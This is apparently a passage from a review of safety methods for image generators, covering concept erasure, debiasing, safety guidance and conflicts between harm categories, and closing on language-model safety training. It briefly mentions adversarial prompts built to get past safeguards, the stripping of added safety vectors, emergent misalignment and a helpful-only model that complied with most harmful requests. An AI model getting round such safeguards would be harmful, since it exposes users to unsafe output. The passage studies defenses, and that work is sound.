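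The test changes two things at once, because the protected list shrinks as the erased list grows, until no artists are left to protect at 1,000 erasures. In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues erased only ten artists and varied how many they protected. They had to protect about 500 to keep the styles of artists on neither list nearly unchanged. They also cite a count of more than 1,800 artists whose style diffusion models can imitate, so a limit near 100 erasures would leave most of those artists open to imitation.

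None of these figures measures whether the styles are gone, and the evidence for that is mostly example pictures. Objects are easier to check because an ordinary image classifier can recognize them. The researchers erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches and golf balls. On average, the classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of the pictures whose prompts requested it, down from 78.2% before the erasure, while its accuracy on the other nine kinds stayed about the same.

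### What UCE did to bias and nudity

To measure gender bias, Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each of 35 professions. UCE reduced the average deviation from an even split (Δ) from 0.67 to 0.22, which is like going from an 84–16 split to a 61–39 split. TIME reduced it to 0.44, or to 0.31 with UCE's protection term added.

The average hides poor results for some professions. Counselors were nearly balanced before the edit (0.06) but clearly unbalanced after it (0.40), and writers worsened from 0.15 to 0.31. Developers improved only from 0.90 to 0.51. These results are surprising because the loop should release a profession only once its ratios are within 0.05 of the goal, which for an even split means a Δ below 0.1. Presumably later edits disturbed professions that had already passed, or the test batches inside the loop were too small to be reliable. CLIP was also used for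 both the tuning and the final scoring, so any consistent mistake it makes about gender would go unnoticed.

For race they show only examples, because they say neither CLIP nor people can classify race reliably from a picture. They also found that attributes interact. The images for "a black person" were 48% men, but those for "a native american person" were 96% men. A developer who raised the share of Native American figures without adjusting gender would therefore add mostly men.

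"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" tested moderation with 4,703 prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures, and counted nude images with a detector called NudeNet. UCE reduced the number by 49%. An earlier method, ESD-u, which fine-tunes the weights outside cross-attention, reduced it by 64% but altered ordinary pictures about twice as much (an LPIPS of 0.23 compared with 0.12).

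The most relevant result for joint application comes from a single model edited to erase 100 artists' styles, debias 35 professions and moderate sexual content. Its average gender deviation was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.22 of the model with only the gender edits. It reduced nudity by 58%, better than the 49% from editing nudity alone. Gandikota and colleagues do not explain the improvement. The combined edit may have covered more than the word "nudity", or erasing 100 artists' styles may also have removed some nudity.

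They give no figures for copied styles or image quality in this combined model. It had all three kinds of edit, but the measurements cover only bias and unsafe content. The missing quality figures matter because erasing 100 styles was already enough to start lowering the CLIP score, and this model also had the other edits.

### Allowing only changes that leave protected text alone

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, a successor to UCE, try to avoid the compromise between editing and protecting. UCE looks for a change Δ to the matrix that disturbs the protected concepts as little as possible. ACE considers only changes that do not disturb them at all. If the columns of T₀ are the protected embeddings, ACE multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P for which

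Δ P T₀ = 0,

so a protected text gives exactly the same keys and values as before.

In the one-number example above, the only such change is zero, so ACE would leave the weight at 1 and erase nothing. In the two-dimensional example, it would reach (0, 1.75), the same answer as UCE, and distort the unlisted concept just as much. The projection helps when there are enough spare dimensions, but it still protects only the concepts the developer lists.

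ACE adds another step because unsafe and ordinary words mix again inside the attention layer, where keys and values both affect the picture. It projects the key targets away from the values of protected text, and the value targets away from the keys, so that what remains of the unsafe concept has less effect.

After 1,000 erasures, ACE had an FID of 47.36, compared with 69.17 for UCE and 14.37 for the original model. Its CLIP score was 29.20, compared with 22.10 for UCE and 31.43 for the original. Both methods cut the share of nude pictures from 14% to 2%, so ACE did less damage for the same reduction. Wang and colleagues describe ACE's pictures after 1,000 erasures as indistinguishable from the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with an FID more than three times as high.

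They also applied ACE to gender bias. Across five professions, the average deviation was about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for UCE. But they do not report testing edits for styles, nudity and bias together in one model, so it is unclear whether the extra room ACE creates would help with a mixed set of edits.

### RespoDiff: two vectors for each concept

*RespoDiff* (Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues, 2025) adds vectors to the generator's internal state without changing its weights. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion compresses the noisy image and then expands it, and RespoDiff adds its vectors at the narrowest layer in between, called the bottleneck. Earlier researchers had found that changing this layer produces meaningful changes in the picture, such as a different expression or age.

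RespoDiff gives each concept, such as "woman" or "violence", two modules. One steers the picture toward the concept (or away from it, for unsafe content), and the other is meant to keep the rest of the picture unchanged. In the main version, both modules are constant vectors added to the bottleneck activation h, giving h + r + m, where r is the steering vector and m is the faithfulness vector.

To train the pair for "woman", the program partly denoises an image with the neutral prompt "a person". It then compares two noise predictions for that half-finished image:

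L_resp = E‖ε("a person", with r) − ε("a woman")‖².

Minimizing this over r makes the network treat "a person" as if the prompt had been "a woman". The program then trains m to bring the prediction back toward the unmodified one:

L_sem = E‖ε("a person", with r + m) − ε("a person")‖².

These two goals conflict, because L_sem reaches zero when m = −r, which cancels the steering. The result therefore depends on λ, the factor that controls how strongly the researchers train m. Raising λ made the images more faithful but less balanced by gender. The gender deviation was 0.12 and the FID 15.63 at λ = 0, compared with 0.14 and 14.91 at their chosen value of 0.5, and 0.29 and 14.17 at λ = 4.

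A single vector trained on both goals gave a gender deviation of 0.16, slightly worse than the 0.14 from two vectors. Its reported image quality was also lower, but its other three scores match those of the steering vector alone to the last digit, so they may have been copied from the wrong row. That leaves the small difference in gender deviation as the evidence for using two vectors.

RespoDiff uses the trained vectors in two ways. For gender, the program picks "man" or "woman" at random for each picture and adds the corresponding pair. This random choice produces the balance and replaces UCE's search for the right α. For safety, the program adds the vectors against violence and nudity to every picture. A deployed service would also have to decide when to skip the random choice, such as when a user asks for a portrait of her grandmother.

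Sreelatha and colleagues report that average gender deviation across 36 professions fell from 0.68 to 0.14, and racial deviation from 0.56 to 0.16, although the vectors were not trained on any professions. The method works poorly for some words. Deviation for construction workers fell only from 1.00 to 0.81, while UCE, which edits each profession individually, reduced it to 0.06. On the larger generator SDXL, gender deviation fell from 0.72 to 0.26.

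Adding "female" to the prompt can also produce more images of women. In the paper's examples for "a photo of an engineer", this placed the women indoors with laptops, whereas the vector changed the person and kept the technical setting. These few pictures cover only one profession, so they illustrate the method's aim more than they show that it works.

For safety, they counted an I2P image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, which detects offensive images in general, flagged it. Averaging their scores for seven categories gives a drop from 0.41 to 0.16. (They print 0.27 as the original model's average, which cannot be right because all seven of its scores are at least 0.34.) Image quality fell more than it did for fairness, with the FID rising from 14.09 to 17.89.

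The safety vectors also helped in categories they were not trained on. The proportion of pictures judged inappropriate fell from 0.41 to 0.15 for hate prompts and from 0.44 to 0.16 for self-harm prompts. These drops do not establish that the categories share a signal for harm, because the categories describe the prompts, while the classifiers judge only whether a picture is inappropriate in some way. If a hate prompt used to produce a bloody scene and now produces a calm one, that would count as progress on hate, even though the vector may have removed only the blood.

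Sreelatha and colleagues trained and scored the fairness and safety vectors separately, and report no test of the two together. When they combined the gender and race vectors at full strength, the gender deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.20, while the racial deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.14. Scaling gender up to 1.1 and race down to 0.9 brought the deviations back to 0.15 and 0.16, respectively. The interference was therefore small and fixable, but the researchers had to find it first. Adding the safety vectors to the same layer might cause more interference, especially since they come from a different neutral prompt ("a scene").

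### One space for fairness and safety concepts

Giving each concept its own vectors treats the concepts as unrelated, even though gender, age and race overlap in the training data. Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, instead learn a common space for eleven attributes: two genders, three racial groups, three age groups, harassment, sexual content and violence.

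They train a small network to reproduce the embeddings that the generator's text encoder gives for prompts about these attributes. This is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". They then apply whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between the coordinates:

z_white = M (z − μ), with MᵀM = Σ⁻¹,

where μ is the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix. If "elderly" and "white" tend to occur together in the student's embeddings, whitening should make it easier to change one without the other. The method uses a blend of the whitened and original embeddings, z_resp, and at generation time adds it to the embedding of the user's prompt:

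z_final = z_prompt + Σ_k γ_k z_resp,k.

Each γ_k sets the strength of one attribute. A second plug-in does the same inside the denoising process and works best in roughly the first 30% of the steps. In an example that added the concept "female" to "a doctor", the text plug-in changed appearance and clothing more than the denoising plug-in did.

All eleven attributes share the same space and training procedure, so more is shared than in UCE or RespoDiff. But each attribute has its own embedding and γ, so there is still no single direction for harm. Whitening removes correlations only within the embeddings, and the generator may still produce related attributes together in its images.

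Azam and Akhtar report an average gender deviation of 0.05 over 35 professions, down from 0.67. The table with this average leaves out UCE, whose own figure of 0.22 is much higher. Another table, of individual professions, includes UCE and also covers prompts written to provoke stereotypes. With these prompts, UCE's deviation rises from 0.39 to 0.84 for nurses and from 0.38 to 0.96 for receptionists, while Azam and Akhtar's method stays at 0.18 or below. This suggests that editing the word "nurse" gives little protection when other words in the prompt are also biased.

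These comparisons are rough. The original model scores 0.92 for doctors in one table and 0.78 in the other, apparently because the baselines come from different earlier experiments. The main paper also reports no FID, so it is hard to tell how much balancing the outputs lowers image quality.

On the I2P benchmark, the average share of inappropriate images fell from 0.41 to 0.20. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method made only for unsafe content, also scored 0.20, and RespoDiff did slightly better at 0.16. The share fell in all seven categories, including from 0.39 to 0.15 for sexual content and from 0.45 to 0.24 for violence.

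Azam and Akhtar show pictures with gender, race and age controls active together, but the main paper reports no test that combines fairness with safety. Good scores on fairness and safety separately would not guarantee good results when the two are combined. Suppose a generator sexualizes women more often than men. Adding women to balance pictures of doctors would then produce more sexualized pictures, and a safety score measured before balancing would not include them. Steering away from sexual content could also worsen the gender balance by making women rarer. Gandikota and colleagues came closest to checking for this when they measured gender balance and nudity in their combined model.

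### SafetyDPO: merging an expert for each category

*AlignGuard* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), first called *SafetyDPO*, changes the model's weights by training on examples. A language model writes unsafe prompts from a list of concepts, and the researchers pair harmful pictures with safe ones. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the image generator to prefer the safe picture in each pair. The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so DPO for image generators usually compares how well the model being trained and a frozen copy denoise each picture.

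One approach is to train a separate "expert" for each category of unsafe content. Each expert is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, giving W + BA. B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W, so each expert takes little compute to train and little space to store.

Loading several LoRAs into one model can make them interfere with each other. The researchers' solution, called Co-Merge, starts from the idea that experts for different categories store what they have learned in different neurons. The procedure is:

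1. Draw a set of unsafe training prompts, with the same number from each category.
2. Run them through the experts and count how often each neuron is activated most strongly.
3. Build one merged LoRA from the neurons with the highest counts.

SafetyDPO is designed from the start to cover several categories with a single deployed model. Unlike the unmerged experts, this model gives each category only part of the final correction. If two categories depend on the same neuron, one presumably loses something in the merge. The equal number of prompts per category at least prevents the largest category from taking precedence every time.

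Liu and colleagues claim that their approach removes seven times as many harmful concepts as the methods they compare it with. That number doesn't show how well the approach works across different types of harm, and all the concepts they describe are types of unsafe content. Researchers also used unsafe content when they retested SafetyDPO and UCE in 2026.

Bias would be hard to add to this design, because neither a male nor a female doctor is the unsafe picture in a pair. A developer could mark the female doctors as preferred, but training would then continue to favor them until the model generated no male doctors, unless something like UCE's loop measured the ratio and stopped it. Copied styles would be easier to add, because a picture in a generic style could serve as the preferred one.

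Merging the LoRA into the generator's weights makes the correction difficult to reverse, which is useful for models that anyone can download. With RespoDiff or the plug-ins of Azam and Akhtar, someone who wants the unsafe behavior back could simply leave out the added vectors.

### The need to name each concept in advance

Sreelatha and colleagues acknowledge that RespoDiff covers only concepts specified before training. If nobody specifies "transgender", the method cannot produce a fair share of transgender people. They propose having a language model suggest new categories and training a pair of vectors for each, without changing the generator or the existing vectors. Finding the missing categories automatically remains an open problem.

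The same restriction applies to the other designs. UCE needs a list of words, Azam and Akhtar's method needs a set of attributes, and SafetyDPO needs categories of unsafe content. How much this matters depends on the harm. A list of artists is easy to extend because artists can ask to be added, and the difficulty is how many names a method can remove from the model. For unsafe content, a few broad concepts may be enough, judging by RespoDiff's results on prompts about hate and self-harm.

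In bias mitigation, an incomplete list can itself cause harm. RespoDiff's race setting steers each generated person toward Black, Asian or white with equal probability. People from other groups would probably appear less often than before. The deviation score would not detect this because CLIP must sort every face into one of the same three groups, so a generator that never drew a Native American doctor could still score a perfect 0.

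A new vector takes little compute to train, but it still needs testing together with the existing ones. The gender deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.20 when the race vector was added. A developer with ten concepts has 45 pairs to test, as well as combinations of three or more.

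## Steering image generation away from several kinds of unsafe content

With safety guidance, a developer lists unwanted content in ordinary words, and the program steers each image away from the whole list while generating it. This requires neither training a new vector for each concept nor changing the model's weights. One direction can represent everything on the list, such as hate, violence and nudity, which makes this the closest that image generators come to a shared signal for harm.

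### Safe Latent Diffusion: one direction from twenty keywords

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, adapted classifier-free guidance for this purpose. Their method, SLD, joins 20 keywords such as "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft" into one text S. At each denoising step the network predicts the noise three times: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt p, and with S. The difference ε(S) − ε(∅) points toward the unwanted content, so SLD subtracts a scaled version of it:

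ε̄ = ε(∅) + w · [ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ · (ε(S) − ε(∅))].

The scale μ takes a separate value for each coordinate of the prediction:

μ = min(1, s · |ε(p) − ε(S)|) where ε(p) − ε(S) < λ, and 0 elsewhere.

(The paper has "max" instead of "min", but only "min" caps the scale at 1, as the paper describes.) Raising the threshold λ makes SLD correct more coordinates. SLD can also start after a few warm-up steps, so that the picture's composition forms first, and it strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step. The strongest of its four presets has no warm-up and sets λ to its maximum, 1.

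Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt and used the same 20 keywords to steer the model away from all seven categories of unsafe content. With the strongest preset, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 9% overall, from 35% to 6% for sexual content, from 43% to 14% for violence and from 40% to 9% for hate. They suspect that most of the remaining 9% are false alarms, because the Q16 classifier flags harmless images at about the same rate. A single list can therefore reduce several kinds of unsafe content considerably. But they did not test a separate list for each category, so they could not tell whether combining the categories weakened protection against any of them.

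SLD also reduced one kind of bias, the model's tendency to generate nudity more often for some countries than others, because it suppresses nudity. The researchers used prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With SLD's second-strongest preset, Japan fell to 12.0% and the average to 9.25%. The ranking of countries partly persisted, with a correlation of 0.52 between the rates before and after.

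### SAFREE: removing unsafe components from the prompt

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, intervene earlier, in the text embeddings that condition the image. Their method works as follows:

1. The program encodes the unwanted keywords and places their embeddings in the columns of a matrix C. The columns span what Yoon and colleagues call the toxic subspace, and P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ projects any vector onto it.
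2. The program leaves out each token of the prompt in turn, averages the other tokens' embeddings, and measures how far this average lies from the toxic subspace. If leaving out "naked" moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, "naked" was probably contributing unsafe meaning. The program flags a token if its distance is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens.
3. For each flagged token, the program replaces the embedding p with P_I (I − P_C) p. The factor I − P_C deletes the part of p inside the toxic subspace. P_I then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the averages from step 2, which keeps it close to the original prompt.

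If the toxic subspace were the horizontal axis of a plane, removing the unsafe part of a token at (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). SAFREE uses the changed prompt for only some denoising steps, about five to nine at the published setting, with more steps when the projection changed the prompt more. A final component weakens some coarse features of the image during generation.

SAFREE reduced nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 3.4%. It was less effective on MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts optimized to get past safeguards, where the rate fell from 95.7% to 58.5%. In a separate run, Yoon and colleagues targeted Van Gogh's style, with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of pictures in which GPT-4o recognized his style fell from 95% to 35%, while its accuracy on four other artists fell from 95% to 85%. SAFREE therefore counts as one method for both nudity and copied style in the "same algorithm" sense. To suppress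 several categories together, a developer puts all the keywords into the same matrix C.

### When the categories interfere

Both methods let developers add keywords freely, on the assumption that a longer list gives broader protection. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark originally written for video generators. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with keywords from different categories. The researchers used NudeNet to evaluate the images from sexual prompts and Q16 for those from violent prompts.

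| Keywords given to SLD | Harmful rate, sexual prompts | Harmful rate, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no guidance) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate + sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guidance using only the nudity category eliminated nearly all nudity, but guidance using all seven categories left most of it. Xiang and colleagues call this interference a "harmful conflict" and distinguish two forms. Guidance for the wrong category can steer an image toward another harm, and merging categories can weaken the guidance for each one.

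For violence, by contrast, every mismatched list lowered the rate, and even "hate" reduced it from 52.8% to 34.6%. "Hate" and "sexual content" together did better than either alone. Combining all seven categories reduced the rate to 13.6%, a large improvement, though the matching list reached 6.2%. One reason may be that the classifiers differ, since guidance that makes a scene generally milder could lower a Q16 score without affecting nudity.

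Two arrows can illustrate both forms of conflict. Suppose that one arrow of length 1 points away from nudity, another of length 1 points away from hate, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. A full push along either arrow has a component of cos 120° = −0.5 along the other, so steering away from hate moves the picture toward nudity. The average of the two arrows has a component of

(1 + cos 120°) / 2 = (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

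along each of them, so each harm gets only a quarter of the original push. At 90 degrees each would get half, and at 180 degrees the arrows would cancel completely. This is only an illustration, because SLD does not average arrows. It joins the keywords into one text and runs the network on that text, and the resulting direction need not be the average of the separate ones.

To test whether the categories really conflict, Xiang and colleagues computed a direction for each one and plotted the directions in three dimensions. Some overlapped and others pointed opposite ways, and their arrangement changed between denoising steps. The plots are weak evidence of conflict because they rely on principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the mean first and can make directions that share a large common part look opposed. They also measured how closely the merged direction matched each category's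 own direction, using essentially a cosine similarity. On sexual prompts, the match with the sexual direction was notably low, which fits the poor result for all seven categories.

The loss from merging appeared in every setting they tried, but its size varied a great deal:

| Setting, sexual prompts | No guidance | Matching category | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, 20 default keywords | 67.2% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
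| SLD, seven category names | 67.2% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| SLD, 42 detailed keywords | 67.2% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Merging did less harm to performance in the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where the result on violent prompts was almost the same with merging (24.0%) as with the matching category alone (22.8%). The wording of the list also matters. With the 42 detailed keywords, all seven categories together did slightly better than "hate" and "sexual content" alone, which left 28.2%.

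The evidence that guidance can make a harm worse is much weaker than the evidence that merging makes guidance less effective. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is about 26 images if each prompt produced one, and chance might explain it. The rate rose similarly with SAFREE and with the short list of category names, but it barely rose with the detailed keywords (to 67.4%) and did not rise with Stable Diffusion 3.

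The arrow analogy also fits SAFREE less well. Adding keywords to C enlarges the toxic subspace, and projecting out a larger subspace removes everything that projecting out the smaller one did, so cancellation can't explain why SAFREE got worse. Perhaps the larger subspace changes which tokens SAFREE flags, or the projection back toward the original prompt restores some of the unsafe content.

### Choosing one category at each step

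Xiang and colleagues' solution, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), keeps the categories separate and applies one at a time. In combination with SLD, it repeats these calculations at every denoising step:

1. For each category i, the network predicts the noise with that category's keywords hᵢ, which gives the direction gᵢ = ε(hᵢ) − ε(∅).
2. The program computes the direction of the user's prompt in the same way, g_p = ε(p) − ε(∅).
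3. It compares the two with the cosine similarity cos θᵢ = gᵢ · g_p / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g_p‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways.
4. It runs SLD with the keywords of the category that has the highest similarity, and ignores the others until the next step.

A picture that first resembles a violent scene and later develops nudity can therefore receive a different correction at each stage. Each category requires one more noise prediction, and with seven categories, the time per picture rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

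The SAFREE version gives each category its own subspace, with projection matrix Pᵢ. The program selects the category with the smallest ‖(I − Pᵢ) p‖, since a small remainder means most of the prompt lies inside that category's subspace. It then applies SAFREE with only that subspace, which adds almost no time. This selection could favor categories with more keywords, because they span larger subspaces and so tend to leave smaller remainders whatever the prompt contains.

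Xiang and colleagues compared CASG with other methods on four collections of unsafe prompts. The other methods included UCE, which edits attention weights, and SafetyDPO, which merges trained experts. The researchers counted an image as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, and measured FID on 1,000 ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 | FID |
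|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | – |
| UCE | 26.7% | 28.2% | 33.0% | 19.4% | 77.4 |
| SafetyDPO | 13.7% | 24.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 49.6 |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 43.8 |
| CASG + SAFREE | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 46.3 |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 52.1 |
| CASG + SLD | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 52.0 |

CASG with SLD had the lowest rate of harmful images on all four benchmarks. The paper's reported reduction of "up to 15.4%" is the difference in percentage points between SLD alone and CASG with SLD on T2VSafetyBench, where adding CASG removed about 61% of the harmful images that SLD had left. On the other three benchmarks, adding CASG lowered the rate by 2.5 to 5.9 points. SafetyDPO came close on CoProV2, a dataset that SafetyDPO's own developers created.

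Better keywords can achieve part of the same gain without any selection of categories. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the default keywords with synonyms, plain SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, and adding CASG lowered it only to 10.6%. But with a more detailed keyword list, CASG still reduced the rate from 19.1% to 7.9%.

A simpler alternative is to have a language model read the prompt and choose the category once, before generation starts. With GPT-4o, this reduced SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench to 12.3%, not far from CASG, but raised it on Unsafe Diffusion from 15.7% to 20.1%. QwenGuard, a model built to classify unsafe text, did worse than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks in this test and worse than plain SLD on two of them. Xiang and colleagues blame misclassified prompts and the fixed choice of category. They did not include a version of CASG that keeps its first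 choice, which could have separated these explanations.

### Pictures that combine harms

CASG applies only one category at a time, so it could have trouble with a prompt for a scene that is both sexual and violent. Suppose two arrows of length 1, again 120 degrees apart, point toward the two harms, and the picture leans along their sum. Its component along each arrow is 0.5. Removing the sexual arrow doubles the component along violence to 1. The program could then select violence at the next step and remove the rest, whereas a merged direction would have removed both at once. Merging therefore has an advantage when harms occur together in similar proportions, while choosing one category is better when a single harm dominates. The benchmarks in the comparison don't report results separately for prompts with several harms, so they don't show how often CASG switches in time.

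Different regions of a picture can also need different corrections. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, divide each harm into smaller "families", such as blood and weapons within violence. Their method, EBSG, uses attention maps to assign each region of the developing picture to the best-fitting family, then steers the region away from that family and toward a safe counterpart, for example from "naked body" to "clothed person". It can therefore correct nudity in one region and blood in another at the same step.

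Kil and colleagues compared treating seven I2P categories separately with treating them all together, using 60 prompts per category. A vision-language model classified each picture as safe, partly safe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt, matching human ratings 82.6% of the time. The safety rate is the share of pictures classified as safe or partly safe, so a picture that has degraded into noise counts as a failure.

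| Method | Each category separately | All seven together |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| SLD, strongest preset | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| EBSG | 73.6% | 73.1% |

These results only partly support a general conflict. Merging lowered SLD's safety rate for sexual content from 86.7% to 78.3% and for violence from 68.3% to 61.7%, the same direction that Xiang and colleagues found. But the rate for shocking content rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, and the average improved. The matching keyword list was also sometimes a poor choice. For self-harm, it gave SLD a safety rate of 5.0%, compared with 43.3% without guidance and 23.3% with all seven categories. Correctly identifying self-harm would help CASG little if its keywords performed that badly.

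SAFREE's average fell by 12.6 points, but Kil and colleagues attribute this largely to pictures that lost their intended content, so harmful content did not increase by that much. EBSG's average barely changed, although its rate for sexual content fell from 98.3% to 88.3% and its rate for illegal activity rose from 46.7% to 65.0%. When the researchers averaged all the families within each category into a single direction, EBSG's average for separate treatment dropped from 73.6% to 67.6%, so a category such as violence may already be too broad for one direction. EBSG's developers also designed the scoring, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over the other methods.

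Another way to avoid averaging is to set a separate limit for each harm. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate at each step how strongly an unwanted concept is present, and look for the smallest change that brings the estimate down to a threshold τ:

minimize ½ ‖ε\* − ε(p)‖², subject to presence(ε\*) ≤ τ.

If the estimate is below τ, the program leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise it pushes the prediction away from the concept in proportion to the excess. In principle, each additional harm could have its own limit, and concepts absent from the picture would not weaken the correction. The limits could still conflict. With the two arrows above, reducing one harm increases the other, so the program might need several rounds to satisfy both limits. Choi and colleagues report strong results for nudity, violence and artists' styles separately. They also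 tried removing several concepts together, but list handling such cases more robustly as future work.

Some unsafe pictures may not match any category on the list. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes cases in which harmless concepts produce unsafe content when combined. CASG would still choose the nearest category for such a prompt, even though none might resemble it closely. COGFD, one method the survey covers, uses a language model to identify these combinations and suppresses them while trying to keep the individual concepts usable.

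### What the CASG tests leave open

The four-benchmark comparison uses only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the conflict was milder in version 3. What counts as harm also depends on the two classifiers. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify the noise from failed generations as safe, so a method can lower its harmful rate by ruining images. The FID scores would not show this because they are computed on images generated from ordinary captions. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that CASG can change what an image shows when the prompt is harmful, and they consider this acceptable.

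Xiang and colleagues did not test CASG on copied styles or stereotyping. A style could be added as another category, since SAFREE and Concept Removal Guidance both suppress styles with the same procedure they use for nudity. But CASG would then have to choose at each step between that style, which also appears in ordinary pictures, and the unsafe categories. Gender imbalance would be harder to include, because it is a harm across many pictures and CASG corrects one picture at a time. Choi and colleagues say their method does not address the biases a model has learned from its data.

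Developers can combine guidance with other safety training to cover more harms, but some combinations work poorly. Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training images. But *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a problem with models trained to forget a concept. The training makes a model ignore words like "Sexual Acts", so those words no longer produce a useful direction to steer away from, even if other prompts can still produce the content. The paper proposes searching each model for a new embedding that still produces the harmful concept, and using it in place of the keywords. The developer then has to run a separate search for every harm in every model, instead of just writing a list of keywords.

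## Training a language model on one harm or on several

The image methods need a word, a direction or a set of examples for each kind of content a developer wants to suppress. But a language model trained to refuse one kind of harmful request may also refuse kinds absent from its training data. This transfer is incomplete, so developers usually train on several harms at once and have to decide how to combine them.

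### Transfer from one harm to others

Earlier researchers found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a narrow set of good examples can make a model behave well in general.

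They began with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to follow instructions without any safety examples. This "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92% of their harmful test requests. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each: 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. For the "broad" copies, the 500 harmful requests covered many harms, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. For each "narrow" copy, they covered a single harm, either harassment or illegal acts.

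The safe answers came from a version of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles:

1. The helpful-only model answers a harmful request. Asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, it listed more than 35 ways.
2. A larger model, Hermes 3, criticizes the answer in light of the constitution and rewrites it, over several rounds.
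3. The researchers pair the final answer with the original request as a training example.

They repeated this with four constitutions. The consequentialist one judges actions by their outcomes, the deontological one sets strict duties and prohibitions, the virtue-ethical one stresses character and good judgment, and the "subordinate" one leaves all goals to humans. In the coworker example, all four led to a refusal, but the reasons differed.

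Del Pinal and colleagues tested the resulting 12 models on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sampled five answers to each. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Test category | Helpful-only | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
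|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| All | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Training on harassment alone cut harmful answers by more than half in every category. Training on illegal acts transferred even better, and for chemical and biological requests it worked as well as broad training. Overlap between categories probably explains some of this, since hacking and making weapons are usually crimes and the researchers screened the illegal-acts examples only for misinformation.

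Two of the results are cleaner tests of transfer because the training examples were screened for the harm being tested. The researchers used two language models to check 700 candidate harassment examples for chemical or biological content, and removed two. The same kind of check found no misinformation among 700 candidate examples of illegal acts. Harassment training achieved about two-thirds of the reduction that broad training did on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts achieved about 86% of the reduction that broad training did on misinformation. So a model can learn a good deal about a harm it has never seen in safety training, but examples of that harm still help. The chemical and biological category is milder than its name suggests, since it includes a test prompt about where to buy party drugs.

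The same figures help show whether training on many harms weakens protection against each one, as merging categories did for image guidance. Every model had 500 safety examples, so a broad model saw far fewer examples of harassment than a harassment-only model. Yet the broad models did slightly better on harassment (4% compared with 6%) and on illegal acts (7% compared with 10%). The harassment result is uncertain because it comes from only 21 requests, and the consequentialist model did slightly worse with broad training. For illegal acts, with 53 requests, broad training was better under all four constitutions.

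The content of the safe answers also mattered. Training on harassment alone resulted in a harmful rate on misinformation of 9% with the virtue-ethical constitution and 52% with the subordinate one, although both sets of examples started from the same requests. The virtue-ethical constitution has an article on truthfulness, which may have helped lower the rate.

### Learning a character or learning to refuse

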